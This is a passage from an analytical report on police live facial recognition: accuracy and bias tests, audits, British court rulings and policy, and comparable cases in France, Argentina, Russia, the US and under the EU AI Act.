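The middle test is weak when there are very few errors. At 0.60 with the looser settings, all seven people with false matches were Asian or black, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If false matches fell at random, that would happen about 1.5% of the time. Mansfield reported no significant imbalance, so he presumably used a different test. The 1.5% figure also makes the imbalance look more striking than it should, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. Still, seven people are too few to show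 that the groups face equal risks.

His own estimates suggest they don't. Using ordinary photographs of the volunteers, he estimated that a Met-style list of 10,000 at the 0.60 threshold would have a false alert rate of about 1 in 4,300 for black men, 1 in 4,700 for black women and 1 in 4,600 for Asian men, but less than 1 in 10,000 for white people and Asian women. On a single day the gap amounts to an alert or two, so it could count as too small to matter. Over a year with more than a million scans, though, it could mean dozens of extra false alerts for black Londoners.

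Differences in detection were smaller. At a threshold of 0.60, the system detected 91% of Asian, 89% of white and 86% of black volunteers, and 90% of men and 87% of women. Black women had the lowest rate, 83%, compared with 90% for everyone else. The p-value for that difference was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so Mansfield classed it as not significant. The same difference might have been significant with a few more volunteers.

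Age and crowding had clearer effects. The system detected 84% of people under 21 and 93% of those over 42. But many of the young volunteers were cadets who came on the busiest day, when taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. On that day, the system detected 77% of people under 170 cm tall and 91% of those above that height.

The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the volunteers had recent, well-lit photographs and had agreed not to look down at their phones near the cameras. The study also did not include operators, so it could not measure how many false alerts they would have caught.

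#### How people used the result

South Wales Police said the study showed "no risk" of the technology breaching equality requirements through bias (Carmarthenshire News Online, *Commitment to facial recognition technology reaffirmed*). That overstates the finding, because the same software produced a clear racial imbalance at a threshold of 0.56. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases". It was right about race at low thresholds, but not about sex, since the false matches were split almost evenly between women and men.

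The Met has since become more cautious than Mansfield advised. It says that by January 2026 it was using a minimum threshold of 0.64, with watchlists of about 16,800 people. At 0.60, a list that long would produce about 1 false alert per 3,500 passers-by. The higher threshold avoids most of these false alerts, but in the study the system also missed 21% of the volunteers at 0.64, compared with 15% at 0.60 with the same detection settings.

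### An audit that every deployment failed

In October 2022, after the walks but before the results were published, researchers at the University of Cambridge tried a broader test. Evani Radiya-Dixit drew "minimum ethical and legal standards" from existing research and turned them into a scorecard. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Audit Scorecard* (2022) offers it to regulators and campaigners. The scorecard covers legal questions as well as matters that are mostly unregulated, such as whom the police consult.

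She applied it to three deployments, listed in Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition*:

| Deployment | Period | Met the minimum standards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Wales Police, live cameras | 2017 to 2019 | No |
| Metropolitan Police, live cameras | 2016 to 2019 | No |
| South Wales Police, mobile phone app | 2021 to 2022 | No |

The centre used the results to support a ban on police facial recognition. But both live deployments in the audit ended before the Court of Appeal's ruling, so their failure is not evidence of how well the police responded to it. Only the phone app came after the ruling, and officers use it to identify one person at a time, which raises different issues from scanning a crowd. The centre acknowledged that police practice had improved.

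Even so, the audit set a standard that a deployment could fail, which the police trials had not done. Police forces had no duty to use it. When the National Physical Laboratory published its results six months later, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required* (2023) welcomed the independent testing but called for more public understanding and oversight.

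### Had the court approved the technology?

By 2022 people disagreed about what the judgment meant, according to the Ryder Review, an independent legal review led by the barrister Matthew Ryder. Some thought the Court of Appeal had accepted live facial recognition as lawful and asked only for better policies. Others thought it had found the legal basis inadequate, so Parliament needed to act.

Both sides could point to parts of the judgment, but the court had not said that only an Act of Parliament could fix the rules. Holgate and Farbey later noted that neither court in the South Wales case had thought it necessary to limit watchlists to serious criminals, or to require reasonable suspicion that wanted people would be at the location. The first reading is therefore closer to what the court decided, though it does not mean that South Wales Police had acted lawfully. The second is better understood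 as an argument about what Parliament should do.

#### Gikay's case for small steps

Gikay (2023), a law lecturer at Brunel University London, argued in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* for improving the existing rules step by step. Gikay thought supporters of a ban or moratorium were reacting to imagined futures in which cameras track people across the country, and had paid too little attention to how British police were using the technology.

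He proposed national rules on watchlists and limits on the time, place and circumstances of deployments. Ministers could make these rules through secondary legislation, which is easier to change than an Act, or forces could put them in local policies. He also saw a conflict between warning the public and catching suspects, because wanted people can read the warning signs. One of his solutions was to use visible cameras only to deter crime and protect the public. The police would search for suspects mainly with hidden cameras, and a judge would have to approve each use in advance except in an emergency.

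Gikay's strongest point is that a detailed statute can become outdated as the software changes, but his evidence of benefits is thin. He cites nine Met deployments between February 2020 and July 2022 that led to about nine arrests, and 13 South Wales deployments in 2017 that led to 15 arrests. Like the results of the earlier trials, these figures include no comparison with officers working without cameras.

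Gikay's plan for hidden cameras also shows how odd the existing law is. In the South Wales case, judges refused to require prior approval partly because the cameras were visible. Under his plan, the public would gain the protection of prior approval only because much of the scanning would become secret.

#### The Lords and the government

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee argued for a statute in a letter to the Home Secretary on 27 January 2024. It accepted that the cameras were useful to the police, but found no clear legal basis or rigorous standards for their use. It wanted Parliament to authorise a framework, and said the government should not wait for another court case. Computer Weekly's *Government dismisses Lords’ concerns over facial recognition* describes the letter and the government's reply.

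The government replied in April that a "comprehensive legal framework" already existed, a claim it made six times. It called the South Wales litigation a test case whose problems the police had since solved. It said that the College's guidance now set out who could be on a watchlist and when the police could use the cameras, and that independent testing meant forces were meeting their equality duty.

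This reasonably answered whether anyone had responded to the judges, but it was less convincing about what happened in practice. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, had told the committee in December 2023 that the force compiled watchlists "not based on an individual, but based on those crime types" attached to custody photographs. The College requires a review before each deployment to ensure that the inclusion of every image is necessary and proportionate. Karen Yeung told the same committee that the police should be able to justify each person's inclusion, which is hard to do for thousands of people in the 24 hours before a deployment.

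The government was also vouching for rules that the Met had decided to review three weeks earlier. The main weakness of Britain's step-by-step approach was that the police wrote most of the new rules, interpreted them and decided when they needed changing. Parliament could fix some limits in statute, but a statute could also approve broad powers and make them harder to challenge.

### More cameras after the fixes

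| Year | Met deployments | Faces scanned by the Met | Other events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 3 | 8,600 on one of the days | Court of Appeal ruling in August |
| 2021 | 0 | None | Government amends the camera code |
| 2022 | 6 | About 125,000 on four of the days | National guidance; South Wales restarts trials |
| 2023 | 23 | Almost 250,000 by early November | Accuracy study; South Wales resumes routine use |
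| 2024 | 180 | Perhaps 1.5 million | Lords' letter and government reply; new Met policy |

The deployment counts come from Garbett. The 2022 face counts are Mansfield's estimates of the crowds, and the 2023 figure comes from freedom of information requests by Byline Times (2023). The 2024 figure is the London Assembly's total of nearly two million for 2020 to 2024, minus the figures for the earlier years. The cameras led to 804 arrests over those five years.

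Wilding and Boffey reported in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* that the number of faces scanned across England and Wales doubled to nearly five million in 2024. Most of those scans must have taken place outside London. Only four forces in the UK had used the technology by April 2024, so South Wales Police probably accounted for many of the scans outside London.

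The ruling affected South Wales Police, which stopped using the cameras because of it and cited the equality judgment when it commissioned tests. The accuracy study very likely would not have happened without the case, since the forces had already deployed the cameras for years without one. The ruling had less to do with the improvement in accuracy, which came from NEC's new software. In London, the pandemic explains the pause at least as well as the ruling does.

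There is no sign that the ruling restrained the scale of police use once the pauses ended. It set no limit on the number of deployments or the length of watchlists, and both grew. The longest watchlist in the Met's trials had 2,401 people. Garbett found that nearly every later list was longer than the one before, and suspects that the Met keeps adding names to a standing list instead of building a new one for each operation.

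The ruling may have made expansion easier. Once the College had written its guidance and the National Physical Laboratory had published its results, ministers could tell Parliament that the police had dealt with the court's objections. But the Met had adopted the technology before the ruling and probably would have expanded its use anyway, perhaps sooner and at a lower threshold. The government also announced £230 million for police technology, including live facial recognition, in its 2024 budget.

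Local politicians affected the number of deployments even less than the judges did. Newham council voted in January 2023 for the Met to stop using the cameras in the borough, but by early 2026 the Met had used them there another 31 times.

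## Courts and reviews in other countries, 2020 to 2026

Some foreign courts and regulators could do more than British evaluators and judges, either because they acted earlier or because they could examine how the system worked. British evaluators could not stop a trial, and the judges who ruled against South Wales Police did not order the force to switch off its cameras. The comparison is rough because several of the foreign cases concern other kinds of software.

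### A school trial that never started

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, in southern France, approved a trial of facial recognition gates at two high schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice, in partnership with the technology company Cisco. The gates would recognise pupils as they arrived, and the system would also track the movements of pupils and visitors. About 100 of the schools' roughly 1,000 pupils were to take part as volunteers, according to Mélenchon's parliamentary question, *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*. The region planned to extend the system later to all its high schools, according to LDH (2020), a human rights league that joined the lawsuit against the trial.

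The league and other groups sued in February 2019. In October the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, opposed the trial as disproportionate, as reported in INA's *La CNIL refuse l'installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées* (2019). The region then argued that the judges had nothing left to decide, because the trial could not go ahead without the regulator's authorisation. In the Tribunal administratif de Marseille's *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), the judges rejected this argument because the region had never withdrawn its decision, and they annulled the decision on 27 February 2020.

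The judges held that the region had no power to launch the trial, even with the schools' agreement, because supervising pupils is the job of head teachers. The region relied on consent from the pupils, or from the parents of those under age, but planned only to have them sign a form. The judges thought a signed form gave too little protection to pupils, who are under the schools' authority. The region had also not shown that ordinary badges, with CCTV if necessary, would be inadequate.

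The case took just over a year, slightly longer than the first stage of the South Wales case. The delay did no harm in Marseille because nobody was using the gates in the meantime. The regulator did more than the court to keep the gates off, but the ruling made it much harder for the region to propose a slightly revised plan. The ruling is less useful against police cameras, since police do not rely on consent to scan a street and work under different data protection rules.

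Another Marseille case failed because the claimants could not prove that the decision they were challenging existed. Two of the same groups asked the court to suspend the city's "intelligent" video surveillance, which they knew about from a magazine article (Hogedez, 2020, *Ordonnance du 11 mars 2020*). According to the court's digest of its rulings, a press article is not enough on its own to prove that an authority has made a decision (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). Opponents of the school trial had a dated document to challenge within two months because the trial had begun with a public vote, but an authority that starts using a system without announcing it is harder to sue in time.

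### Inside the Buenos Aires system

In 2022, a court found Buenos Aires's launch of live facial recognition unconstitutional (Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo*, 2022). According to the judgment, the city launched the system on 25 April 2019. The city had about 9,500 cameras and could run the software on 300 of them at a time.

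The rules for the watchlist were much stricter than in Britain. The police could search only for people who were wanted by a court and listed in a national database of fugitives. Each morning the system collected the changes to that database and requested photographs of the people listed from the national civil registry. A committee of the city legislature and the city's ombudsman were supposed to oversee the system.

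ODIA, an Argentine group that works on law and technology, sued in 2020. Other claimants joined, including CELS, a human rights organisation. They said the system was right only 54% of the time. They got this figure by dividing the number of people handed over to the courts up to the end of October 2019 (1,648) by the number of alerts up to mid-August (3,059). The first count covers a longer period, so the share of alerts that led to an arrest was probably lower. But officers may have failed to act on some correct alerts. CELS counted 141 people held by mistake, which would be about 8% of everyone held.

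#### The judge checks the official account

Roberto Gallardo, the judge then in charge, used a power to order evidence on his own initiative. In November 2021 he visited the police monitoring centre, where officials told him the system had been off since April 2020 because people were wearing masks. They also said the watchlist updated automatically and nobody could add a person by hand.

Gallardo asked two national bodies for their own records. The fugitives database listed about 40,000 people, but since the launch the city's security ministry had sent the civil registry about 9.9 million requests for data, covering about seven million different people. The ministry was therefore looking up far more people than the database listed. The registry could not tell what each request was for, so the figure does not prove that the city put millions of people on a watchlist.

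On 11 April 2022, Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system and told the airport security police, a national force, to seize its data for forensic examination. In July, the city's top court removed him from the case and upheld the city's challenge to his order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). Judge Elena Liberatori replaced him, and the forensic evidence stayed in the case.

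| What officials told the judge | What the examination found |
| --- | --- |
| The system was off from April 2020 | Police used it occasionally until 12 December 2020 |
| The watchlist contained only people in the fugitives database | Thousands of people on it did not appear in the database records |
| Nobody could add people by hand | The data included manual entries, among them 84 marked "Interpol" |

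Somebody had also manually and permanently deleted the records of 356 people, so nobody could check why the police had been looking for them. The system had 17 administrator accounts, which Liberatori said could not be linked to real people.

Liberatori wrote that the system had searched for 15,459 people without a court order. That number is probably too high, because she added 7,414 unmatched records in one file to 8,045 in another. The first file fed the second, so many people may be in both. Some people may also have been wanted when the police added them and dropped out of the database later, though keeping people on a watchlist after the courts have stopped looking for them is also a serious fault. Even the lower figure of 8,045 is about a fifth of the 40,689 people loaded into the search engine.

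This evidence was quite different from that in the South Wales case, where the judges found most of the problems by reading the force's policies. The written rules in Buenos Aires were clear and narrow, and a court that had read only those might well have approved the system. The examiners included technical consultants whom the city had put forward, which makes the findings harder to dismiss as the work of opponents.

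#### The conditions for switching it back on

On 7 September 2022 Liberatori declared the launch unconstitutional because the city had not put the legal safeguards in place. The legislature had still not set up its committee by November 2021, more than a year after the law that provided for it. Liberatori also annulled everything the ministry had done with the system without a verifiable court order. The city could not restart the system until the oversight bodies existed and were working properly.

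Both sides appealed. In April 2023 the city's appeal court, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, upheld the ruling in *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2023) and added two conditions. The oversight bodies must have the software tested for different effects on different groups, and the city must explain the system at neighbourhood security forums and pass residents' comments to the ministry.

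The city had said it only licensed the software and that the developer would not reveal the source code. As in the South Wales case, the authority still had to check for bias despite the supplier's secrecy. In Buenos Aires, though, the check had to come before the cameras could be switched back on. The claimants had also asked for a complete ban, which the appeal judges called premature because the system had never run with all its safeguards.

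The Buenos Aires system was still suspended at the end of 2025, according to *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025). Under the ruling, the cameras stay off until the legislature and the ombudsman do their jobs, whereas in Britain they keep running when Parliament fails to act.

However, the judge's halt restrained early use less than it seems, because the pandemic had mostly shut the system down two years earlier. The police had used it continuously for only 11 months, until March 2020. The lawsuit prevented the system's return but did not protect the people wrongly held in 2019.

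The ruling also applied to only one city. Brodersen reports that several provinces were adopting similar systems. The province of Mendoza has since regulated its own system by decree, for use with arrest warrants, missing people and checks on house arrest, according to Yori's *Este es el decreto que reglamenta el reconocimiento facial en las cámaras*. Perfil's opinion article *La vigilancia de Javier Milei y Jorge Macri* (2026) describes an expansion of surveillance, including facial recognition, by both the national and city governments.

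### An end date for the Olympic cameras

A French law of May 2023 authorised the country's next big trial and required an evaluation committee to report on it. The law let the authorities use software to analyse live video from CCTV and drones at large sporting, leisure and cultural events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software looked for eight kinds of incident, such as someone entering a closed area, an abandoned bag or a fire. The law excluded facial recognition and set the trial to end on 31 March 2025.

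The committee was less independent than an outside university team. It had 13 independent members besides its chairman, including academics, members of parliament and a judge. Another ten represented the services that used the software or helped run the trial, including the national police and the Paris transport operator.

In Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the committee reported very mixed results:

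| Task | Technical performance |
| --- | --- |
| Entry to closed areas, movement of people or vehicles, crowd density | Generally satisfactory |
| Crowd movements | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects and firearms | Uneven |
| Fires and people who had fallen | Very unsatisfactory |

The software alone led to extremely few interventions. It was most useful where there were too few officers to watch an area but enough to respond to an alert. The Olympics, which justified the trial, were a poor place to test the software because there were police everywhere. Most of the evaluation also concerned software from one company, Wintics. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that neither the committee nor members of parliament thought the software had contributed significantly to the security of the Games.

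The committee found no breach of the constitution, EU law or the rules of the trial, but thought the public notices could have been clearer. It said that whether to abandon the system, extend it or make it permanent was a political choice and not part of its job.

According to a summary of a later inquiry by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it. The summary then gave reasons for an extension, including that users liked the software and the committee had found no harm to civil liberties. By this reasoning, a trial that produces little evidence gets extended. The law could have avoided this by requiring a particular benefit and ending the trial if the committee did not find it.

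Parliament voted to extend the trial, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the transport security bill that legislators had attached it to. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then took up the trial again, according to a paper from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

The end date had some effect, since the authorities needed a valid new law to continue and briefly failed to get one, though the poor results did not cause that failure. Outside the trial, some local authorities and private operators kept using similar software without permission, which the committee wanted to stop.

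France's rights ombudsman proposed publishing each authorisation 48 hours before an event, so that people would have time to go to court. Opponents would then know what to challenge and when, which would help with the problem in the failed Marseille case.

### Lawsuits after an arrest

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v Russia* on 4 July 2023. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police identified him from pictures online and arrested him in the metro a few days later. *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho* (2023), a digest from Argentina's public defence service (MPD), covers the case.

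No police record showed that officers had used facial recognition. The judges inferred that they had, partly because the police had found the protester so quickly and the government gave no other explanation. The judges held that using the technology against a peaceful protester had breached his right to private life. They also held that his arrest and conviction over the protest had breached his right to free expression.

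The judges were willing to infer that the police had used the technology, which eases the problem of proof that also came up in the South Wales case. But the ruling came almost four years after the arrest. Russia had by then left the Convention system, so the ruling was unlikely to change anything in Moscow.

In the United States, some people have sued for damages after police mistakenly arrested them. These cases mostly involve police comparing a picture of a suspect with stored photographs after a crime, rather than using live facial recognition. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, allowed one such lawsuit to proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

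Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, whom he accuses of relying only on a facial recognition match. Judge Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer the immunity that often protects American officials from such claims. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether he is liable.

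A claim like this can put more pressure on the police than a declaration, because the amount at stake depends on the harm to the person arrested. It mainly helps people who are arrested, and only if they find out that software was involved. It would also leave the technology in use. According to the complaint, the local police department's policy already allowed a match to be used only as a lead for further investigation, so winning the case would mostly enforce the department's own rule.

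The case also shows how prior approval can fail. The detective needed a warrant, but Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued it if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. An official who approves something in advance may know only what the applicant chooses to reveal. Gallardo avoided this problem in Buenos Aires by getting records from other institutions.

### Prior approval under the EU AI Act

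Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to get permission before testing certain "high-risk" systems outside the laboratory. These systems, listed in an annex to the Act, include remote biometric identification and software for screening job applicants. The developer must write a testing plan, and a national regulator, called a market surveillance authority, must approve both the plan and the test.

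A test may normally last up to six months, and the developer can extend it for another six by notifying the regulator and explaining why. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The regulator can inspect the test without warning and can order the developer to change or end it.

These powers are much stronger than those of any British evaluator. But under Article 60, if the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An overworked regulator could therefore let a test through without examining it. The Marseille region, by contrast, could not start its trial without the regulator's authorisation.

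Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the testers must delete their personal data afterwards. A British-style operational trial would not meet these conditions, since an alert could lead to an arrest. Police would have to run a trial more like the one with volunteers in Berlin, or test the software on passers-by without acting on the alerts.

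Article 60 also covers only tests before a product goes on the market or into service. Police in London and South Wales bought a commercial product from NEC, so a force in their position today could argue that it was deploying a finished system, even if it called the exercise a trial.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025. It allows exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass a law to use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, the police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

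Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026. That is too recent to know how often regulators will refuse a test, or how much they will learn about a system from its developer's plan. The Act leaves the European Commission to set the detailed contents of those plans, and it does not apply to trials in Britain.

### The foreign cases compared

| Case | When the check acted | Could it stop the system? | Evidence | What happened next |
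| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marseille schools, 2019 to 2020 | Before the trial started | Yes, the regulator withheld authorisation and the court annulled the decision | The region's published decision and consent plan | The trial never ran |
| Marseille smart cameras, 2020 | After press reports of the project | Yes, but only if claimants could prove that a decision existed | A magazine article | The claim failed |
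| Buenos Aires, 2022 to 2023 | Three years after launch, with the system mostly idle | Yes, and it could set conditions for a restart | Seized data and records from national bodies | Still suspended at the end of 2025, while provinces adopted similar systems |
| French Olympic video, 2023 to 2025 | During and after the trial | The committee could not, but permission expired on a fixed date | Site visits, operators' data and a public survey | Parliament voted to extend it, the Constitutional Council struck that out, and a new bill took it up again |
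| *Glukhin v Russia*, 2023 | Almost four years after the arrest | No, it could only find a violation and award compensation | Inference from how the police had found him | Russia had already left the Convention system |
| Kentucky, 2026 (not live recognition) | Two years after the arrest | No, the claim is for damages against a detective | The police investigation and the warrant application | The lawsuit continues |

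## The London case, 2024 to 2026

Britain's second major case about live facial recognition also began with police questioning the wrong person. On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. He is a black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that works to keep young people away from violence. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant. The brother had been accused of seriously injuring Thompson and had then breached his bail.

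According to the judgment by Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch, whose director Silkie Carlo saw the mistake happen, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. The officers let him go after checking police records about his brother.

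Thompson and Carlo sued the Met in May 2024, and the High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The Met had adopted a policy almost seven months after the stop, and by the time of the ruling the case was about whether that policy was clear enough, no longer about the stop itself.

### How the stop dropped out of the case

In their original claim, the claimants argued that the policy in force when the police stopped Thompson put too few limits on watchlists and locations. In June 2024 the Met asked to pause the case while it reviewed that policy. The claimants refused, but a judge granted the pause until 11 September, the day the new policy came out. The claimants then amended their claim to challenge the new policy. In December both sides settled the original claim. The Met agreed to pay Thompson, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy.

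No court therefore ruled on whether the stop was lawful, or on the policy that had governed the cameras for more than four years. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, wrote that nobody had shown them any part of the policy. Unlike the claimant in the South Wales case, this one had been stopped by police after a false alert, but the judges still did not have to decide how serious such a mistake is.

Settling was sensible for Thompson, and a ruling on an abandoned policy might have achieved little. But the outcome means a police force can use a policy for years, replace it once somebody sues, and have the court examine only the replacement.

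Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the new policy. The Met decided to hold a review on 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the claim, so the lawsuit probably didn't start the review unless the Met already expected to be sued, though it may still have affected the review's result. The group also says the Met removed broad watchlist categories for victims, associates and people at risk of harm. That is only partly right, because the police can still search for vulnerable people and victims of serious crime when specific intelligence suggests they will be at a location.

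### What the new policy allows

The Met may use the cameras for three purposes:

| Permitted use | Where the cameras can go | Whom the police can search for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotspots | A crime hotspot, an area where missing people are likely to be, or access routes within about 300 metres of either | Five categories in a crime hotspot; all missing people the Met is looking for in a missing person hotspot |
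| Protective security | Near critical infrastructure, or near a public event where intelligence points to a threat to public safety | Several categories, including suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and people convicted of terrorism offences |
| Specific intelligence | A place where a particular person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, certain supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, and victims of serious crime |

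The Met used the protective security category for the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival and for a few hours at Heathrow Airport that November. The lawsuit was mainly about crime hotspots, where the watchlist can include:

- people whom the local command is seeking for the types of offence associated with that hotspot;
- people suspected of serious crimes;
- people wanted by the courts;
- people under court orders connected with the hotspot's offence types;
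- offenders whom several agencies supervise to protect the public.

A senior officer approves the offence types for each hotspot. The permitted types include terrorism and firearms offences, but also theft, drugs, property damage and immigration offences, so the policy does not reserve the cameras for the most serious crimes.

The officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate, and must refuse permission if a less intrusive method would achieve the same objective. Under the policy, officers must consider the effect on protests and on sensitive places such as clinics and schools. The more people a deployment affects, the harder it is to justify, so the policy gives the number of people scanned more weight than the Court of Appeal did in the South Wales case. However, the people who apply these tests and approve deployments all work for the Met.

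#### How the Met chooses a crime hotspot

A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live facial recognition, explained in a witness statement how the force identifies hotspots. The Met lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to opposite corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred. It also takes the scores of neighbouring hexagons into account, so that crimes just across a boundary count.

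London covers about 1,570 square kilometres, so the grid must contain roughly 15,000 hexagons, about 3,800 of them hotspots. Because the ranking is relative, a quarter of every command area qualifies however safe it is, and the number of hotspots would stay the same if crime halved everywhere.

Police can identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence reports or "operational experience as to future criminality", or any combination of these. The judges took their description of the grid from Chiswick's statement rather than the policy. Nobody could tell from the policy's definition alone which streets qualify. The Met normally announces each deployment on its website beforehand.

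### How much of London qualifies

The claimants argued that the policy let the police pick almost any busy part of London and hope that someone on the watchlist would walk past. They relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, who estimated how much of the city the hotspot rule covered. The Met replied with its own figures.

| Estimate | Hotspots | Access routes | Total | Share of what |
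| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utley, first estimate for the new policy | 47% | 38% | 85% | All land |
| Utley, revised estimate | 52% | 10% | 62% | Roads, tracks, paths and roadsides |
| Met, all hotspot land | 25% | Not given | Not given | All land |
| Met, hotspot land where cameras could go | 7.6% | Not given | Not given | All land |

Utley first included back gardens and the Thames in his estimate, and treated everywhere within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. After Chiswick objected, he counted only roads and paths, and used the Met's own access routes.

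The Met's 7.6% understates the share of London's usable public space that lies in hotspots, because it excludes unusable land from the hotspots but not from the rest of the city. Hotspots cover 25% of London, and the usable public space inside them covers 7.6%, so about 30% of hotspot land is usable. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, about a quarter of London's usable space lies in a hotspot. The fairer comparison is therefore around 25% for the Met against 52% for Utley, before adding access routes.

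The wording of the policy may explain much of the remaining gap. An area qualifies if its crime rate or its rate of increase in crime is in the top quarter. The two tests together could cover 25% to 50% of London, and Utley's 47% of all land is near the top of that range. The Met's scoring method, as Chiswick described it, doesn't include the rate of increase. It seems that Utley measured what the policy permitted, while the Met measured what it did in practice.

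Holgate and Farbey did not need to choose between the estimates. They pointed out that Utley had looked at only one of several limits on the cameras, and that his reports did not cover how busy places were, which the claimants' argument depended on. Chiswick gave examples showing that crowds and hotspots do not always coincide. The Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and Thornton Heath were both hotspots, but the cameras recorded about 97 faces a minute at Westfield and only about nine in Thornton Heath. Tower Bridge and Tate Modern are busy but did not qualify as hotspots.

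More fundamentally, the judges saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and whether it is lawful.

### Why the court accepted the policy

The claimants argued that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion, and that the interference with privacy, free expression and free assembly was therefore not in accordance with the law. They did not dispute that the Met had the power to use the cameras.

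The judges, Holgate and Farbey, took the legal test from a 2019 Supreme Court ruling. Under that test, a rule fails if it gives officials discretion so broad that its scope depends in practice on their will rather than on the law. They treated this as a ban on arbitrary decisions, not on broad powers. They quoted Lord Sumption's statement in the 2019 ruling that "how much discretion is too much" is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had chosen not to argue.

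This test largely decided the case. The claimants objected that the police could scan too much of London, but the judges only had to ask whether the policy set real criteria. They did not consider it arbitrary to choose the top quarter of places for crime instead of the top tenth, even though this makes many more places eligible.

On this view, the South Wales case was easy to distinguish because South Wales Police had no criteria for locations and could put almost anyone of interest on a watchlist, whereas the Met's policy dealt with both in detail. The judges also found it "telling" that the claimants had not named a missing safeguard. The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, had proposed several when he represented Edward Bridges against South Wales Police, such as requiring reasonable suspicion that a wanted person would be at the location. Neither court in that case had required this,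 which may be why he did not propose it again.

On this reading, the 2020 ruling requires the police to have rules about people and places, but the rules can be broad.

The judges went a little too far in dismissing how much of London the rule covered. Lord Sumption had also written that a rule can be so vague or general that it has much the same effect as unlimited discretion. If a hotspot rule covered all of London, people could not use it to predict where the cameras would be, so coverage must matter at some point. But a rule that excludes 38% of London's roads, on the claimants' own figures, still imposes some limit.

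#### Operational experience

Squires argued that "operational experience" was too subjective a basis for choosing a hotspot. The judges disagreed because officers must use that experience to answer a specific question, whether crime in the area is in the top quarter. They also accepted the Met's explanation that the phrase meant the whole organisation's knowledge, not one officer's hunch. They contrasted the Met's policy with an earlier terrorism law that let officers stop and search people without any particular suspicion, which the European Court of Human Rights had found unlawful in 2010.

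The policy limits what officers have to conclude but gives much less detail about the evidence they need. An outsider could check a ranking based on crime statistics, but would find it hard to check one based on the Met's experience.

#### Watchlists from the other side of London

The claimants also objected that someone who lived and committed crimes in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The Met accepted that suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders, three of the five categories of people on hotspot watchlists, had no link with the location. The judges answered that the police must still be trying to find somebody at the hotspot, and that adding other names to the watchlist then caused "no more or less intrusion" on innocent people's rights.

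Longer watchlists produce more false alerts. The Met had raised its match threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 by late July 2024, so the extra risk is now small. It had 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, and in four of those cases officers took no action with the passer-by.

Under the new policy, Thompson's brother would still qualify for a hotspot watchlist anywhere in London, because a court wanted him. The higher threshold seems more likely than the policy to prevent a similar stop, though two brothers may look alike enough to score above it.

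### The equality commission steps in

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that enforces equality law, submitted written arguments and evidence. It accepted that responsible use of the technology could help the police, but wanted a stronger justification for using it at protests. It also asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive the cameras were, because the technology had advanced since 2020. More intrusive methods need more precise rules, so a finding that the cameras were more intrusive could have made the policy harder to defend.

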